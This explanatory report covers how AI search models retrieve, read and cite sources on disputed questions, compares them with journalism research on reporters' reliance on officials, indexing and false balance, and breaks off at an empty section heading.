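# How AI models with web search choose and weigh sources on disputed questions

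## How a model gets from a question to a cited answer

A retrieval-equipped model is a language model that fetches documents, usually by web search, and uses them to answer a question. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity can all do this, and Google's AI Overviews put the same kind of answer above the ordinary search results. The user types a question, software picks a handful of pages out of a very large number, and the user gets back a few paragraphs with links. A question is disputed if informed people or public camps give conflicting answers to it, and on such a question, a different handful of pages could have produced a different answer.

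Many of these systems are search agents, which write their own queries and decide when to search again or stop. The companies describe the sequence similarly, and every step involves choosing sources.

### The steps, and the choice in each

When someone asks whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, the model first has to decide whether to search. Google describes a workflow in which Gemini determines whether a search could improve the answer. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web search tool*, Claude searches for information that is current, changing or outside its training data, and answers directly when established facts are enough. A disputed question could fall into either category, and an answer from training alone may cite no sources. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 answers given by systems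 in search mode in spring 2025 and found no logged page visit for 15.6% of them.

The model then writes its search queries. "Minimum wage job losses" and "minimum wage employment effects meta-analysis" are both sensible queries for the same question, but they will probably return different pages. Anthropic says a single fact usually takes one to three searches, and a comparison can take ten or more.

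A search engine answers each query with a ranked list, so part of the choice of sources happens outside the model. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the same 11,500 queries through three Google products: Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On average, any two shared only 11 to 18% of the sources that either one returned. On debate-style questions, AI Overviews and Gemini shared 10%. Publishers also affect the list, since some block AI crawlers. So do developers who build on these tools. OpenAI, for example, lets them limit a search to up to 100 web domains or exclude up to 100.

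Then the model may open some of the results. OpenAI's logs record searching, opening a page and searching within a page as separate actions. The order of reading matters because what the model finds early affects what it searches for next, which page it opens next and when it stops. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two open models the same pools of studies from systematic reviews, once with the supporting studies first and once with the opposing studies first. They scored each study from −1 to 1 by the direction of its evidence. The average score of the studies that the models read differed by about 0.24 between the two orders.

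The model keeps some passages and drops the rest. Claude can write and run code that filters search results before they reach its context window, the text available to a model as it writes. "Deep research" systems, which produce long reports, pass material through several agents. One summarizes pages, another turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, checked sentences at each hand-over in three open-source systems. In Nvidia's AI-Q, snippets copied straight from a page had lost necessary context 3.8% of the time, while 70.8% of the sentences sampled from the notes written later contained an unsupported statement or a citation mistake. The percentages are approximate, because the test covered only 20 research tasks and the automated judge matched human labels on 76% of the sentences in a check,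 but the gap between copying and rewriting is too large for these limitations to explain.

Last, the model writes the answer and attaches citations. Several pages often support the same sentence, so the model has to choose one or a few to cite. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) logged a GPT-5.4 agent as it answered 129 everyday questions. About three quarters of the pages they reviewed contained a passage supporting some fact the answer needed. The agent retrieved a median of 12 pages per question and cited a median of 6. It cited 85% of the pages that first appeared at the top of a results list and 43% of those that first appeared in fifth place.

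The agent cites higher-ranked pages more often, probably mostly because better pages rank higher. Selvam and Ghosh tested the effect of position itself by swapping two pages that supported the same fact and having the agent write the answer again. The higher position raised a page's chance of being cited by about 8 percentage points in the main test and had no effect in a second. Some of the variation is chance. When the agent rewrote answers from identical material, whether a page was cited changed in 15% of cases.

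### Retrieved, read, cited, relied on

Studies of these systems count pages, and they do not all count the same ones. Four sets need keeping apart:

- Pages retrieved: everything the search tool returned.
- Pages read: those whose text, in whole or in part, was in the context window.
- Pages cited: those the answer links to.
- Pages that changed the answer: those without which the answer would have come out differently.

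Each set can include pages that are missing from the one before it. Strauss and colleagues found that 7% of the links cited by OpenAI's GPT-4o search models were missing from the models' search logs. A page can also change an answer without being cited, for instance by prompting a new query or leading the model to avoid a claim.

The gap between the pages a model retrieves and the pages it cites is the easiest to measure, if the logs are complete. For Perplexity's Sonar models, Strauss and colleagues counted a median of 10 pages in the log and 5 in the answer. For GPT-4o both medians were 2, but they suspect that OpenAI had trimmed the log to roughly the pages cited. OpenAI now offers developers a list of every URL the model consulted, and notes that this list is often longer than the list of citations.

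Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Strauss and colleagues use "read" for any page in the search log, even without evidence that its text reached the model. Grossman and colleagues use "retrieved" and "cited" interchangeably. The two papers' figures therefore describe different sets of pages.

A model can cite a page without opening it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and that such limited contact with the cited documents contributes to claims stronger than the evidence warrants. A model could still read much of a page without opening it, because search results can include page text. In Selvam and Ghosh's set-up, each result came with up to 10,000 characters of it. But a model that rarely opens pages may have seen only the excerpts that the search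 tool chose.

A model can also open a page without getting its main content. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, fetched web pages with a simple download program and with a full browser. Of the pages the simple program received with the web's standard success code, 20.9% lacked their main content. The program had instead fetched a bot check, an error message, an empty page shell or a fragment of the page, but the log recorded a success.

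### When the answer does not rest on the cited page

A citation can be correct and still misreport where the answer came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that says Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that fact. The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from the document, but post-rationalized if the model already had the answer from training and then found a document to match. A user can't tell which happened by clicking the link, because the document is the same either way.

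Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tried to measure how often this happens. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, a question and five passages, and told it to end every sentence with one citation. Then they copied four consecutive words from one of its sentences to the end of a passage it had not cited for that sentence, left the originally cited passage in place, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words from that sentence to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary.

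The citation moved to the doctored passage for 9 to 15% of cited sentences on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 3% on a set built from web text. The test is designed so that the rate is zero without the four planted words, so those words account for the whole effect. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was slightly less faithful on the web text set.

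The experiment used small models, fixed passages, and factual rather than disputed questions, so these numbers are not an error rate for ChatGPT or Claude. Khan and Bhuyan also note that once the words are in the doctored passage, a model that cites it could be following the instruction to answer from the passages. A citation that does not change may still be post-rationalized. The experiment does show that a few matching words are enough to attract the citation in a noticeable minority of cases.

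Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange forums to ten commercial models with web search, downloaded the cited pages and had another model compare each page with the sentence that cited it. Of 761,495 citations, 30.6% distorted the page, with rates ranging from 12.3% for the best model to 44.9% for the worst. In most of these cases, the claim appeared nowhere on the page, so the model is very unlikely to have taken it from there.

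Some of that 30.6% may come from faulty downloads. Seo and colleagues could retrieve only 58.3% of the cited addresses, and although they discarded very short texts, a bot check can still be mistaken for the page itself. In Zhang's study, treating every success code as real content raised the share of cited sources that seemed to have silently changed, from 5.8% to 21.9%. Even so, it would take a lot of bad downloads to explain a threefold difference between models on the same questions. The citations that passed were tested only for whether the source supported the claim, and the model may have had the claim before it found the source.

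An easier approach is to measure how closely the answer resembles each cited page. Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, did this with a score from 0 to 1 based on word overlap, position and repeated mentions. Perplexity cited 16.4 sources per prompt and ChatGPT cited 6.9, but ChatGPT's cited pages had an average score of 0.27, compared with 0.06 for Perplexity's. An answer that cites more pages therefore doesn't necessarily make more use of them. But the study comes from the industry that works to get pages cited by AI, and resemblance is weak evidence of influence because two texts can agree simply by stating the same common fact.

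The direct test of whether an answer depends on a cited page is to remove the page and see whether the answer changes. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) describes a careful version for agents that search a network of linked texts. One condition removes everything the agent cited, and another removes an equal amount of uncited material that the agent could plausibly have retrieved, because losing any material may hurt an answer. None of the studies above ran such a test on a commercial product's live search, so they don't show how often its answers to disputed questions depend on the pages it cites.

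### Four kinds of disputed question

Which pages should matter depends on why people disagree. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about conflicting documents in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*. Two pages may give different birth years for Michael Jordan because one is about the basketball player and the other is about a professor. A good answer reports both years, but it should leave out a third page that gives an invented one. Most disputed questions fall into four kinds, according to why people disagree.

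- Experts largely agree but the public is split. *Are humans the main cause of recent warming?* Climate scientists overwhelmingly answer yes, while a sizeable part of the public in some countries does not. A search can turn up plenty of pages on either side, and their number is a poor guide to the evidence.
- Experts are divided. *Does a higher minimum wage reduce employment?* Competent economists have reached different results, and the answer may depend on the size of the increase and on the local labour market. A model that relies on one well-known study has taken a side, perhaps without any sign of it in the answer.
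- The dispute is about values. *Should voting be compulsory?* Research can show what compulsion does to turnout. It cannot settle whether a state may fine people for staying at home.
- The facts are still coming in. *What caused this morning's plane crash?* In the first hours dozens of pages may repeat a single early report, and a page that was accurate at noon can be wrong by evening.

A question can be of more than one kind, and its kind can change over time. "Should the minimum wage rise?" combines the economists' dispute with one about values, and the question about the crash will change kind once investigators publish their findings.

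### Reporters as a comparison

Reporters were deciding whom to call, believe and quote long before language models existed, and journalism researchers have counted the results for decades. Their work gives anyone who audits a model a set of measures and a human baseline. *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (Minici, Consonni and colleagues, 2025) already treats models as news editors with their own policies. But a reporter can telephone a source to clarify an ambiguous statement or learn something unpublished, while a model usually has to work with what is already online and accessible to it. A model's habits also recur in millions of answers, whereas a newspaper's readers can pick up a rival with different habits. Minici and colleagues cite a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day in 2025 and estimate that 1.3 to 5% of queries to such systems concern news. Together,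 those figures would mean roughly 30 to 125 million news queries a day, enough for a bias too slight to notice in one reporter's work to matter a good deal.

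## Content analyses of news: whom reporters quote and whose disagreements they report

Content analysis is the systematic counting of what texts contain. A researcher picks a sample of news stories, writes rules for sorting their contents, and has coders apply the rules. Ideally, two or more coders work separately so that the researcher can check how often they agree. Journalism researchers have used content analysis to study who supplies the news and whether the range of opinion in the news follows the range of opinion among officials.

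### Who supplies the news

Leon Sigal's 1973 study of front-page stories in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* sorted information by the channel that brought it to the reporter. Shoemaker and Reese describe the categories in *Mediating the Message* (1996). Routine channels are official proceedings such as trials and hearings, press releases, press conferences, and scheduled events such as speeches. Informal channels include background briefings, leaks, and other news organizations' reports. In enterprise channels, the reporter takes the initiative by arranging an interview, witnessing an unplanned event, or doing independent research.

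Routine channels made up 58.2% of the total, informal channels 15.7% and enterprise 25.8%. Interviews accounted for 23.7 of the 25.8 percentage points for enterprise, leaving about 2% of the total for what reporters saw for themselves, looked up or worked out. For stories filed from Washington, Sigal counted only the channel that supplied the lead or most of the story, and the routine share was 72%. The two newspapers were among the richest in the country, so lack of money is a poor explanation for their reliance on routine channels.

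Knowing the channel is not enough to identify the kind of speaker, since an interview that the reporter requested may be with a cabinet secretary and a hearing may feature a tenant facing eviction. Wheatley (2019), in *Typology of News Sourcing*, found the existing classifications of channels unsatisfactory and built a new one with eight types. Boland (1998), in *Introduction to US Politics*, reproduces a table from a textbook by Doris Graber in which governments supplied 55% of the sources of front-page stories, people linked to some group 24%, and private persons 4%. Local papers' own stories relied on the federal government half as much as those of the *Times* and *Post* (16% against 32%), but state and local officials made up most of the difference, and private persons still supplied only 6%. The table gives no sample size, so small differences in it mean little, but the gap between governments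 and private persons is large.

The sociologist Herbert Gans combined a count with long observation inside newsrooms in *Deciding What's News* (1979), which Reese describes in *Managing the symbolic arena*. Gans sampled six months of *Newsweek*, taking alternate months in 1967, 1971 and 1975, and divided the people in the stories into "knowns" and "unknowns". The unknowns, who got a fifth of the space, were protesters, victims, offenders and other ordinary people. They made the news mostly by disrupting something or breaking a law.

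Gans also spent several months each at NBC, CBS, *Newsweek* and *Time* between 1965 and 1969, and returned to three of them in 1975. This fieldwork provided evidence about which other people reporters could have called and why they didn't. Counts of published stories can't show this, although they do show that officials dominate. The fieldwork is limited because it covered only four national organizations, all reporting on the United States to an American audience. Reese adds that an observer who starts inside the newsroom can easily underestimate the power of outside sources.

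### Why reporters go to officials

Deadlines help explain why reporters rely on government for news. Newspapers and newscasts need new stories every day, and government produces them on a schedule. Gans found that the president was the most "economical" person to cover, because reporters always know where he is and nearly anything he does is suitable as news.

Reporters first use official sources because they are convenient, then come to depend on them through regular contact. Sigal argued that competition pushes reporters toward the official line. A reporter can get an exclusive through weeks of legwork or through a leak, and the leak takes far less work. To keep getting leaks, the reporter has to stay on good terms with officials and accept the much larger flow of routine announcements.

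Official statements also take little work to check, in the limited sense that journalism often requires. A reporter who writes that the Pentagon has announced something needs to establish only that the Pentagon announced it. If a villager gives a different account, the reporter has to find out who the villager is, whether they were in a position to see what happened, and whether anyone else confirms it. Shoemaker and Reese point out that relying on official sources saves a news organization from paying for specialists and research.

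Finally, attribution lets reporters shift the blame for a false claim to its source. The sociologist Gaye Tuchman described objectivity as a ritual that protects journalists. They put statements in quotation marks, report the conflicting statement, and keep themselves out of the story, though both statements may be false. When a critic charged that the press had passed on Ronald Reagan's version of reality in the 1984 campaign, the CBS correspondent Bill Plante replied that reporters had conveyed what Reagan said was reality, and that audiences ought to learn the difference. In the 1950s, reporters followed the same routine when they published Senator Joseph McCarthy's accusations of communism, correctly attributed, though few of them believed the accusations.

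Reporters don't have to like the government to rely on official sources, and they also rely on familiar sources outside it. Albert Hunt, Washington bureau chief of the *Wall Street Journal*, once banned several experts because he was tired of seeing them in the paper, but he ended the ban when he needed to quote a couple of them in a column. Gans saw editors prefer stories that another outlet had already run, usually treating the *New York Times* as the arbiter. Here, "elite source" means any official, large institution or leading news outlet whose position makes it easy and acceptable to use as a source.

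In *Policing the Crisis*, a 1978 book about British press coverage of mugging, Stuart Hall and colleagues made the stronger claim that officials are the "primary definers" of news. In their view, officials speak early and with authority, so they settle what the story is about, and everyone who speaks later has to argue on those terms. Once the police have described some robberies as a crime wave, for example, a critic ends up debating prison sentences instead of asking whether there is a wave. *Militarized journalism*, an account of American war coverage, stresses that Hall did not mean the media transmit unchallenged propaganda. He thought their power lay in making official definitions so much a part of the culture that people take them for granted.

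Philip Schlesinger objected in 1990 that this assumes officials speak with one voice. Ministries brief reporters against each other, and officials compete for reporters' attention and can lose control of a story to rivals or to people outside government. If so, a source has to win the role of primary definer each time rather than getting it automatically with the office. In *Bringing the Sociology of Media Back In*, Benson (2004) recalls Schlesinger's related warning that research on journalism had too often been "media-centric".

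The source counts can't settle this argument, because government officials could make up 55% of front-page sources whether they agreed on everything or openly disagreed with each other. To choose between Hall and Schlesinger, a researcher has to record what officials disagreed about and check whether coverage changed when their disagreements changed.

### Indexing, and the test on Nicaragua

Bennett (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States*, proposed that journalists "index" the range of views in both news and editorials to the range of views in mainstream government debate. Under this hypothesis, journalists include more views from critics outside government when officials disagree than when they agree. The range depends on officials with enough power to affect the outcome, so a lone dissenter in Congress doesn't widen it much. Bennett excluded special coverage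 such as elections, and expected the pattern to be most consistent in coverage of military decisions, foreign affairs, trade and macroeconomic policy.

Bennett got the idea from following the news and reading earlier research, and took a breakfast conversation with Tom Brokaw, then the anchor of NBC's evening news, as a sign that it might be right. When Bennett pointed out that the network had stopped covering El Salvador once Congress stopped arguing about it, Brokaw asked what else the media were supposed to do.

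Bennett's test case was the debate over military aid to the contras, rebels whom the Reagan administration was backing against the government of Nicaragua. A majority in the House of Representatives resisted the aid for about three years, then approved it in 1986 after a campaign that accused vulnerable members of being soft on communism. Because official opposition collapsed while public opposition barely changed, averaging almost 60% in polls, the case is close to a natural experiment.

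Bennett took all 2,148 items listed under Nicaragua in the *New York Times Index* from January 1983 to mid-October 1986. Two coders read the summaries and recorded each opinion on contra policy, who voiced it, and whether it was for, against or mixed. They found 1,177 opinions, 889 of them in news stories. American government sources voiced 604 of those 889, and domestic sources outside government voiced 139. Opinion polls appeared 30 times, and were in the headlines of five of the 1,860 news stories.

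For the test, Bennett divided the period into 17 intervals and compared official opposition in the news pages with opposition on the paper's editorial and opinion pages. The two rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.63 on one measure and 0.76 on another (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one). As the House vote approached, congressional opposition fell from 19% of all opinions in one interval to 5% in the next. Editorial opposition fell to the bottom of its range, even though three of the paper's four regular columnists opposed the contra war throughout and the *Times* had a liberal reputation that should have made it hard to silence on this subject.

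This is good evidence that the paper's opinion pages moved with the congressional debate it reported, but it is less certain that they followed Congress. Zaller and Chiu (1999), in *Government's Little Helper*, point out that Bennett measured opinion in Congress by what the *Times* printed about it. If the paper slanted its reports of Congress towards its own editorial line, its opinion pages would match those reports even without indexing. Members of Congress might also have been following the press. Bennett's study also covered only one issue in one newspaper.

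### What happens to views outside the range

Indexing is a hypothesis about how wide a range of views reporters will include. Daniel Hallin, in a 1986 book on American coverage of the Vietnam War, described how reporters treat a view according to which of three spheres it falls in. The *sphere of consensus* contains values and beliefs that reporters assume everyone shares, so they see no need for an opposing voice. The *sphere of legitimate controversy* contains disputes between parties and other established institutions, and reporters apply the familiar rules of balance to these. The *sphere of deviance* contains views that reporters regard as beyond serious discussion, so they leave them out or report them as a curiosity or a threat.

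An issue can move between legitimate controversy and consensus. Reporters treated Contra aid as a legitimate controversy while the House resisted it, and it drifted towards consensus when the House gave in, although most of the public had not changed its mind. A story can therefore give both parties equal space and still leave out what most people think. This differs from false balance, which treats a question as evenly contested when the evidence is lopsided. Bennett noticed that people with views outside the range of official opinion usually got into the news through protests or lawbreaking, which put them in a bad light from the start, as Gans had found of the people he called unknowns.

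The spheres are a useful classification, but they don't predict much on their own, because a researcher can always decide after the fact that an omitted view must have been in the sphere of deviance. Later researchers tested Bennett's hypothesis, which predicts where the border should be at a given moment and so can be proved wrong.

### Later tests

Zaller and Chiu tried to correct Bennett's design. They studied 42 foreign policy crises between 1945 and 1999 and measured opinion in Congress without relying on the press, mainly from roll-call votes and floor speeches. To measure coverage, they had coders rate about 25 paragraphs per crisis from *Time* and *Newsweek* as hawkish, dovish or neutral. In the 35 crises up to the Gulf War, the correlation between opinion in Congress and the magazines' coverage was 0.63, the same as Bennett's lower figure.

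Zaller and Chiu also looked for signs that Congress was following the press. If it was, the link between the two should be strongest in votes, where cautious members can't easily avoid taking a position, and weaker in speeches, which only committed members give. The link was slightly stronger in speeches, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. A third possibility was that politicians and journalists react alike because they share a culture, as when the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner. But the link was about as strong in crises where their shared culture suggested no obvious response, such as whether to intervene in Angola. Zaller and Chiu acknowledge that neither check is decisive, but together the checks make the objections less worrying.

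In two of Zaller and Chiu's cases, the Soviet takeover of Poland in 1945 and President Kennedy's decision to send military advisers to Vietnam in 1961, nobody in Congress made a speech about the event. Zaller and Chiu found only six paragraphs on the first and ten on the second in the magazine issues they used. *Time* gave Poland a few lines under the heading "Major Development". Agreement among officials may reduce how much the press reports, as well as influence which side it takes.

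The 1990s cases fit the hypothesis much less well. In seven crises after the Gulf War, a given shift in congressional opinion was accompanied by only about a fifth as much change in coverage as in the earlier cases. The most likely reason is that the enemy was no longer communist. When Zaller and Chiu split all the cases by whether the enemy was communist, using one coder's ratings, the slope relating coverage to congressional opinion was 0.79 for communist enemies, close to one for one, and 0.17 for the others. Officials began encouraging coverage of starvation in Somalia months before the president sent troops there in 1992, and both magazines then turned sharply sceptical.

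Television coverage of the Gulf crisis of 1990–91 didn't closely follow debate in Congress either. *When News Norms Collide, Follow the Lead* (Althaus, 2003) examined policy discussion on the evening news and found far more criticism of American involvement from sources outside the American government than from the debate among the country's political leaders. Critical coverage also didn't generally rise and fall with official criticism. That is stronger evidence against the indexing hypothesis than a low share of critics would be, because the hypothesis predicts that the two will move together.

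In *Whose Views Made the News*, Hayes and Guardino (2010) analysed all 1,434 stories about Iraq on the ABC, CBS and NBC evening news from August 2002 to the invasion in 2003. Bush administration officials were the most quoted sources, opposition Democrats and anti-war groups were hardly quoted, and the coverage overall favoured war. Yet the networks often reported opposition from abroad, especially from Iraq and from governments such as France's that wanted a diplomatic solution. In a later book, *Influence from Abroad*, they argue that these foreign voices led many Democrats and independents to oppose the war while their own leaders supported it.

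The coverage therefore included views from outside the debate in Washington. Most of the people who voiced them were also officials, from other countries and the United Nations, while the views of American protesters barely appeared. The case is evidence against indexing, the claim that coverage follows the range of views among officials, if that means only *domestic* officials. It is not evidence against the claim that reporters rely mainly on elite sources. A study that coded only whether statements were for or against the war would have missed this.

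Studies of how the press covered Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers mistreated detainees, reached different conclusions because they counted different things. Bennett, Lawrence and Livingston argued in 2006 and 2007 that the press, particularly the *Washington Post*, had accepted the administration's account of isolated abuse by a few bad apples. They argued that the rival account, in which high-level policy had led to torture, was absent or nearly absent. In *Abuse, Torture, Frames, and the Washington Post*, Porpora, Nikolaev and Hagemann (2010) searched the same newspaper for longer descriptions of what had happened and who was responsible, rather than single words, and found that the rival account had a considerable presence.

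Studies also disagree about how much officials opposed the White House at the time. Porpora and colleagues argue that a newspaper challenged the White House with little elite opposition to draw on. *Some dared call it torture* (2011), which coded White House, military, congressional and news messages, reports that Democrats consistently challenged the White House's framing and that the press echoed them only selectively. If so, journalists used only part of the official dissent available to them, which isn't quite what indexing predicts either. Counting words is easy to repeat but misses articles that describe a policy of torture without using the word. Coding for whole arguments catches those articles but requires more judgment from the coder.

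The evidence is much stronger for elite sourcing than for strict indexing. Officials dominate the sources in nearly every count, but how closely the range of opinion in the news follows officials' disagreements depends on the period, the enemy, the medium, and whether foreign governments count as officials.

### The case for quoting officials

Journalists often have good reasons to quote officials. Officials often know the most about a subject because they have the intelligence reports, the budget figures and the staff, and their decisions are frequently the news. Someone who wanted to know in 1986 whether the contras would get $100 million needed to know how members of the House were going to vote, which interviews with the public could not have shown. Elected officials also have a claim to represent people that an articulate bystander lacks. Bennett thinks it generally reasonable to give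 officials a privileged voice unless their debate shuts out a stable majority of the public or their conduct raises doubts about propriety.

Early in the contra dispute, a *New York Times*/CBS poll found enormous confusion about which side the United States was backing in various Central American conflicts, which gave editors a reason to prefer a congressional hearing to that poll. But the *Times* gave the polls less attention in later years, when confusion had declined.

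The defence works best for reporting what officials have decided, and less well for establishing whether their claims are true. During the contra debate, people in the administration were secretly selling arms to Iran and using the profits to support the rebels, which Congress had prohibited. They knew more about it than anyone, and had the strongest reasons to keep quiet. The same job often gives an official both expertise and a stake in the matter, so a good reporter or model has to assess which of the two a statement reflects.

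### Two predictions for models

The reasons reporters choose officials have rough counterparts in a search agent. Instead of a deadline, the agent has limits on how many searches it can run and how much text it can read. Official sites tend to be open and clearly written, while some news publishers block AI crawlers. Citing a ministry also looks safe. Whether these pressures produce the same habits has to be tested, and the newsroom research suggests two things to look for.

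The first is that **the range of cited views should narrow when officials agree**. As Nicaragua shows, a fair test needs official opinion to converge while the evidence and the wider disagreement stay roughly the same. Otherwise, the answer might be narrower because the question has been settled on the merits. Foreign governments need their own category, given what happened with Iraq. Because the news a model finds may already be indexed to official opinion, the pages it cites should be compared with all the pages it retrieved. If the cited pages are as narrow as the retrieved ones, the model has inherited the pattern, and if they are narrower, it has added to it.

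The second is that **official pages should displace those of affected people and local reporters**. There is a decent reason to expect the opposite. Fink's dissertation on how journalists find sources describes some who saw potential in databases and other digital search tools for getting beyond "the usual suspects". A search agent can open a small-town newspaper about as easily as a government site, if the newspaper allows it access. But many affected people never publish anything, and some local reporting sits behind a paywall, so much of the displacement could happen before the model chooses its sources. The informative cases are those where the search returned both an official page and a local one, and both contain the fact the answer needs. If the model still cites the official page much more often, and does so even on questions where the agency's own conduct is in dispute, then it favors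 official sources as reporters do, even though the local source was just as easy for it to reach.

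## False balance: how often it occurs and what it does to readers

A reporter who can't tell which of two claims is right can still quote someone on each side. Journalists call this balance, and the communication researchers Sharon Dunwoody and Hans Peter Peters called it "a surrogate for validity checks". It becomes false balance when a story presents two sides as closer in evidence or expert support than they are.

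Quoting one expert from each side can be fair on one question and misleading on another. *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) takes examples from a panel of economists at leading American universities. On whether a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 38% agreed, 36% disagreed and 27% were uncertain. A story that quotes one economist who agrees and one who disagrees reflects this split roughly, although it leaves out those who were uncertain. On whether a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel economy rules for cars, 93% agreed and 2% disagreed. Quoting one economist from each side on this question would wrongly suggest to readers that the panel was evenly divided.

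The cause of global warming resembles the carbon tax question. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) cites several studies in which about 97% of the relevant scientists agree that humans contribute to warming. Giving equal space to someone who blames natural cycles is therefore false balance. On the minimum wage, the concern is the opposite mistake of reporting only one camp. Giving each view due weight, meaning space and emphasis in proportion to the evidence and informed support behind it, avoids both mistakes.

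### Newspapers on the cause of warming

Boykoff and Boykoff produced the most widely cited count in *Balance as bias* (2004). They searched the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal* for "global warming", found 3,543 news stories from 1988 to 2002, and drew a sample of 636. Of these, 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming. About 53% were balanced, meaning they gave roughly equal attention to the human contribution and to the idea that natural fluctuations could explain all the warming. Another 35% reported both views but emphasized the human contribution, which Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to the science. About 6% emphasized doubts about the human contribution, and about 6% presented only the human contribution.

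Most stories in 1988 and 1989 emphasized the human contribution to global warming, but the balanced format took over in 1990. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute the change to the growing politicization of the issue and to a small group of vocal sceptics. They also cite an earlier finding that government officials overtook scientists as the most quoted sources in 1989 and 1990, while the US government was starting to resist mandatory emissions cuts. That looks a lot like indexing, in which the press reflects the range of views among officials. If so, some of what critics call false balance arose because the press covered a scientific question according to how officials were split on it.

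Interest groups could also exploit false balance. In a plan leaked in 1998, industry opponents of climate policy proposed recruiting scientists who shared their views and training them in public relations, with a media budget of $600,000. They intended to judge their success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science, a measure much like the one Boykoff and Boykoff used.

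*Special Interests and the Media* (Shapiro, 2014) uses an economic model to suggest when interest groups mislead people by paying to find credentialed advocates. In the model, a journalist reports on expert opinion to a voter. Advocates are easier to find when experts are divided, so the presence of advocates on both sides can give the voter some information about expert opinion. But competition between the groups can reduce the information that reaches the voter, especially where the economic stakes are large and scientists are likely to agree. This is plausibly because a group with enough money at stake will find an expert even when there are few to choose from.

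Newspapers have changed since then. *Flogging a dead norm?* (Boykoff, 2007) found that American coverage still diverged significantly from the scientific consensus in 2003 and 2004, but that the divergence declined in the next two years. British coverage showed no major divergence over the whole period. McAllister and colleagues, who include Maxwell Boykoff, then sampled 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Of the 2,662 that dealt with the causes of climate change, 90% were accurate, 150 (about 6%) were balanced and 113 (about 4%) denied or played down the human role. The balanced share was also about 6% in the *New York Times* and *Washington Post*, which both studies covered.

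The later sample includes letters and editorials, which the 2004 study left out. This probably lowers the balanced share, because opinion pieces usually take a side. But it can't explain a fall from 53% to 6%. Even if half the later articles were opinion pieces and none of them were balanced, the rate in the news stories would be only about 12%.

The 2004 figure is badly out of date as a description of newspapers, but people still use it as one. McAllister and colleagues counted 808 citations of the study since 2016 and say that other researchers often cite it as evidence of a continuing problem. Coverage did get worse for a while after hackers released climate scientists' emails in late 2009, and in 2010 the accurate share was 82%. Some conservative papers also did much worse than the rest, mainly because of articles that denied or played down the human role in climate change rather than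 false balance. In Canada's *National Post*, 20% of the relevant articles did this, while 9% were balanced.

### Disputes over the coding

Boykoff and Boykoff also coded coverage of what to do about warming. Of 367 articles, 78% gave roughly equal attention to cautious or voluntary measures and to urgent or mandatory ones. They called this bias too, arguing that scientists agreed that immediate and mandatory action was necessary.

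John Fleck objected on the blog Inkstain (2008) that this confuses what science has to say with what people should do about it. He noted that Maxwell Boykoff had since drawn the same distinction, when he criticized a debate moderator for asking presidential candidates in a single question whether climate change was a serious threat and whether humans caused it. Fleck's argument is the stronger one, because scientists can estimate the consequences of a delay, but whether governments should compel people to act also depends on values. His objection undermines the 78% figure but has little effect on the 53% figure, and he accepted that the study had found significant problems in how journalists described the science.

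The 53% figure has a different weakness, because the scientific consensus changed between 1988 and 2002. In its first assessment, in 1990, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, still said that the observed warming could be largely due to natural variability. It reported a discernible human influence in its second assessment, completed in 1995. A balanced story from 1991 was much closer to the evidence than the same story would have been in 2002, so the study probably overstates false balance in its early years.

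Rice, Gustafson and Hoffman (2018), in *Frequent but Accurate*, argue that researchers have often counted any sign of disagreement in an article without recording who disagreed or about what. They took 1,855 articles published in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* between 2005 and 2015 and coded the type of opinion, its source and its topic together. Of 139 cases of disagreement, 79 involved government officials and concerned policy or law. Reporting that senators disagree about a climate bill is accurate when they do. The coders found only nine cases in which a story portrayed scientists as part of a controversy over the causes of climate change, and some of those may have set scientists against non-scientists rather than each other. They coded only the first instance of each type of opinion in an article, so they could have missed a sceptic quoted after an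 argument between senators, but they say that later instances tended to repeat the same source and topic.

An article can count toward the 90% accuracy figure without telling a doubtful reader anything about the scientific consensus. One of McAllister and colleagues' examples of accurate coverage is an article about a senator who promises a bill to cut emissions. The passage they quote treats human-caused warming as a fact and doesn't mention how many scientists agree, which is reasonable journalism.

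### Who gets named, and what gets left out

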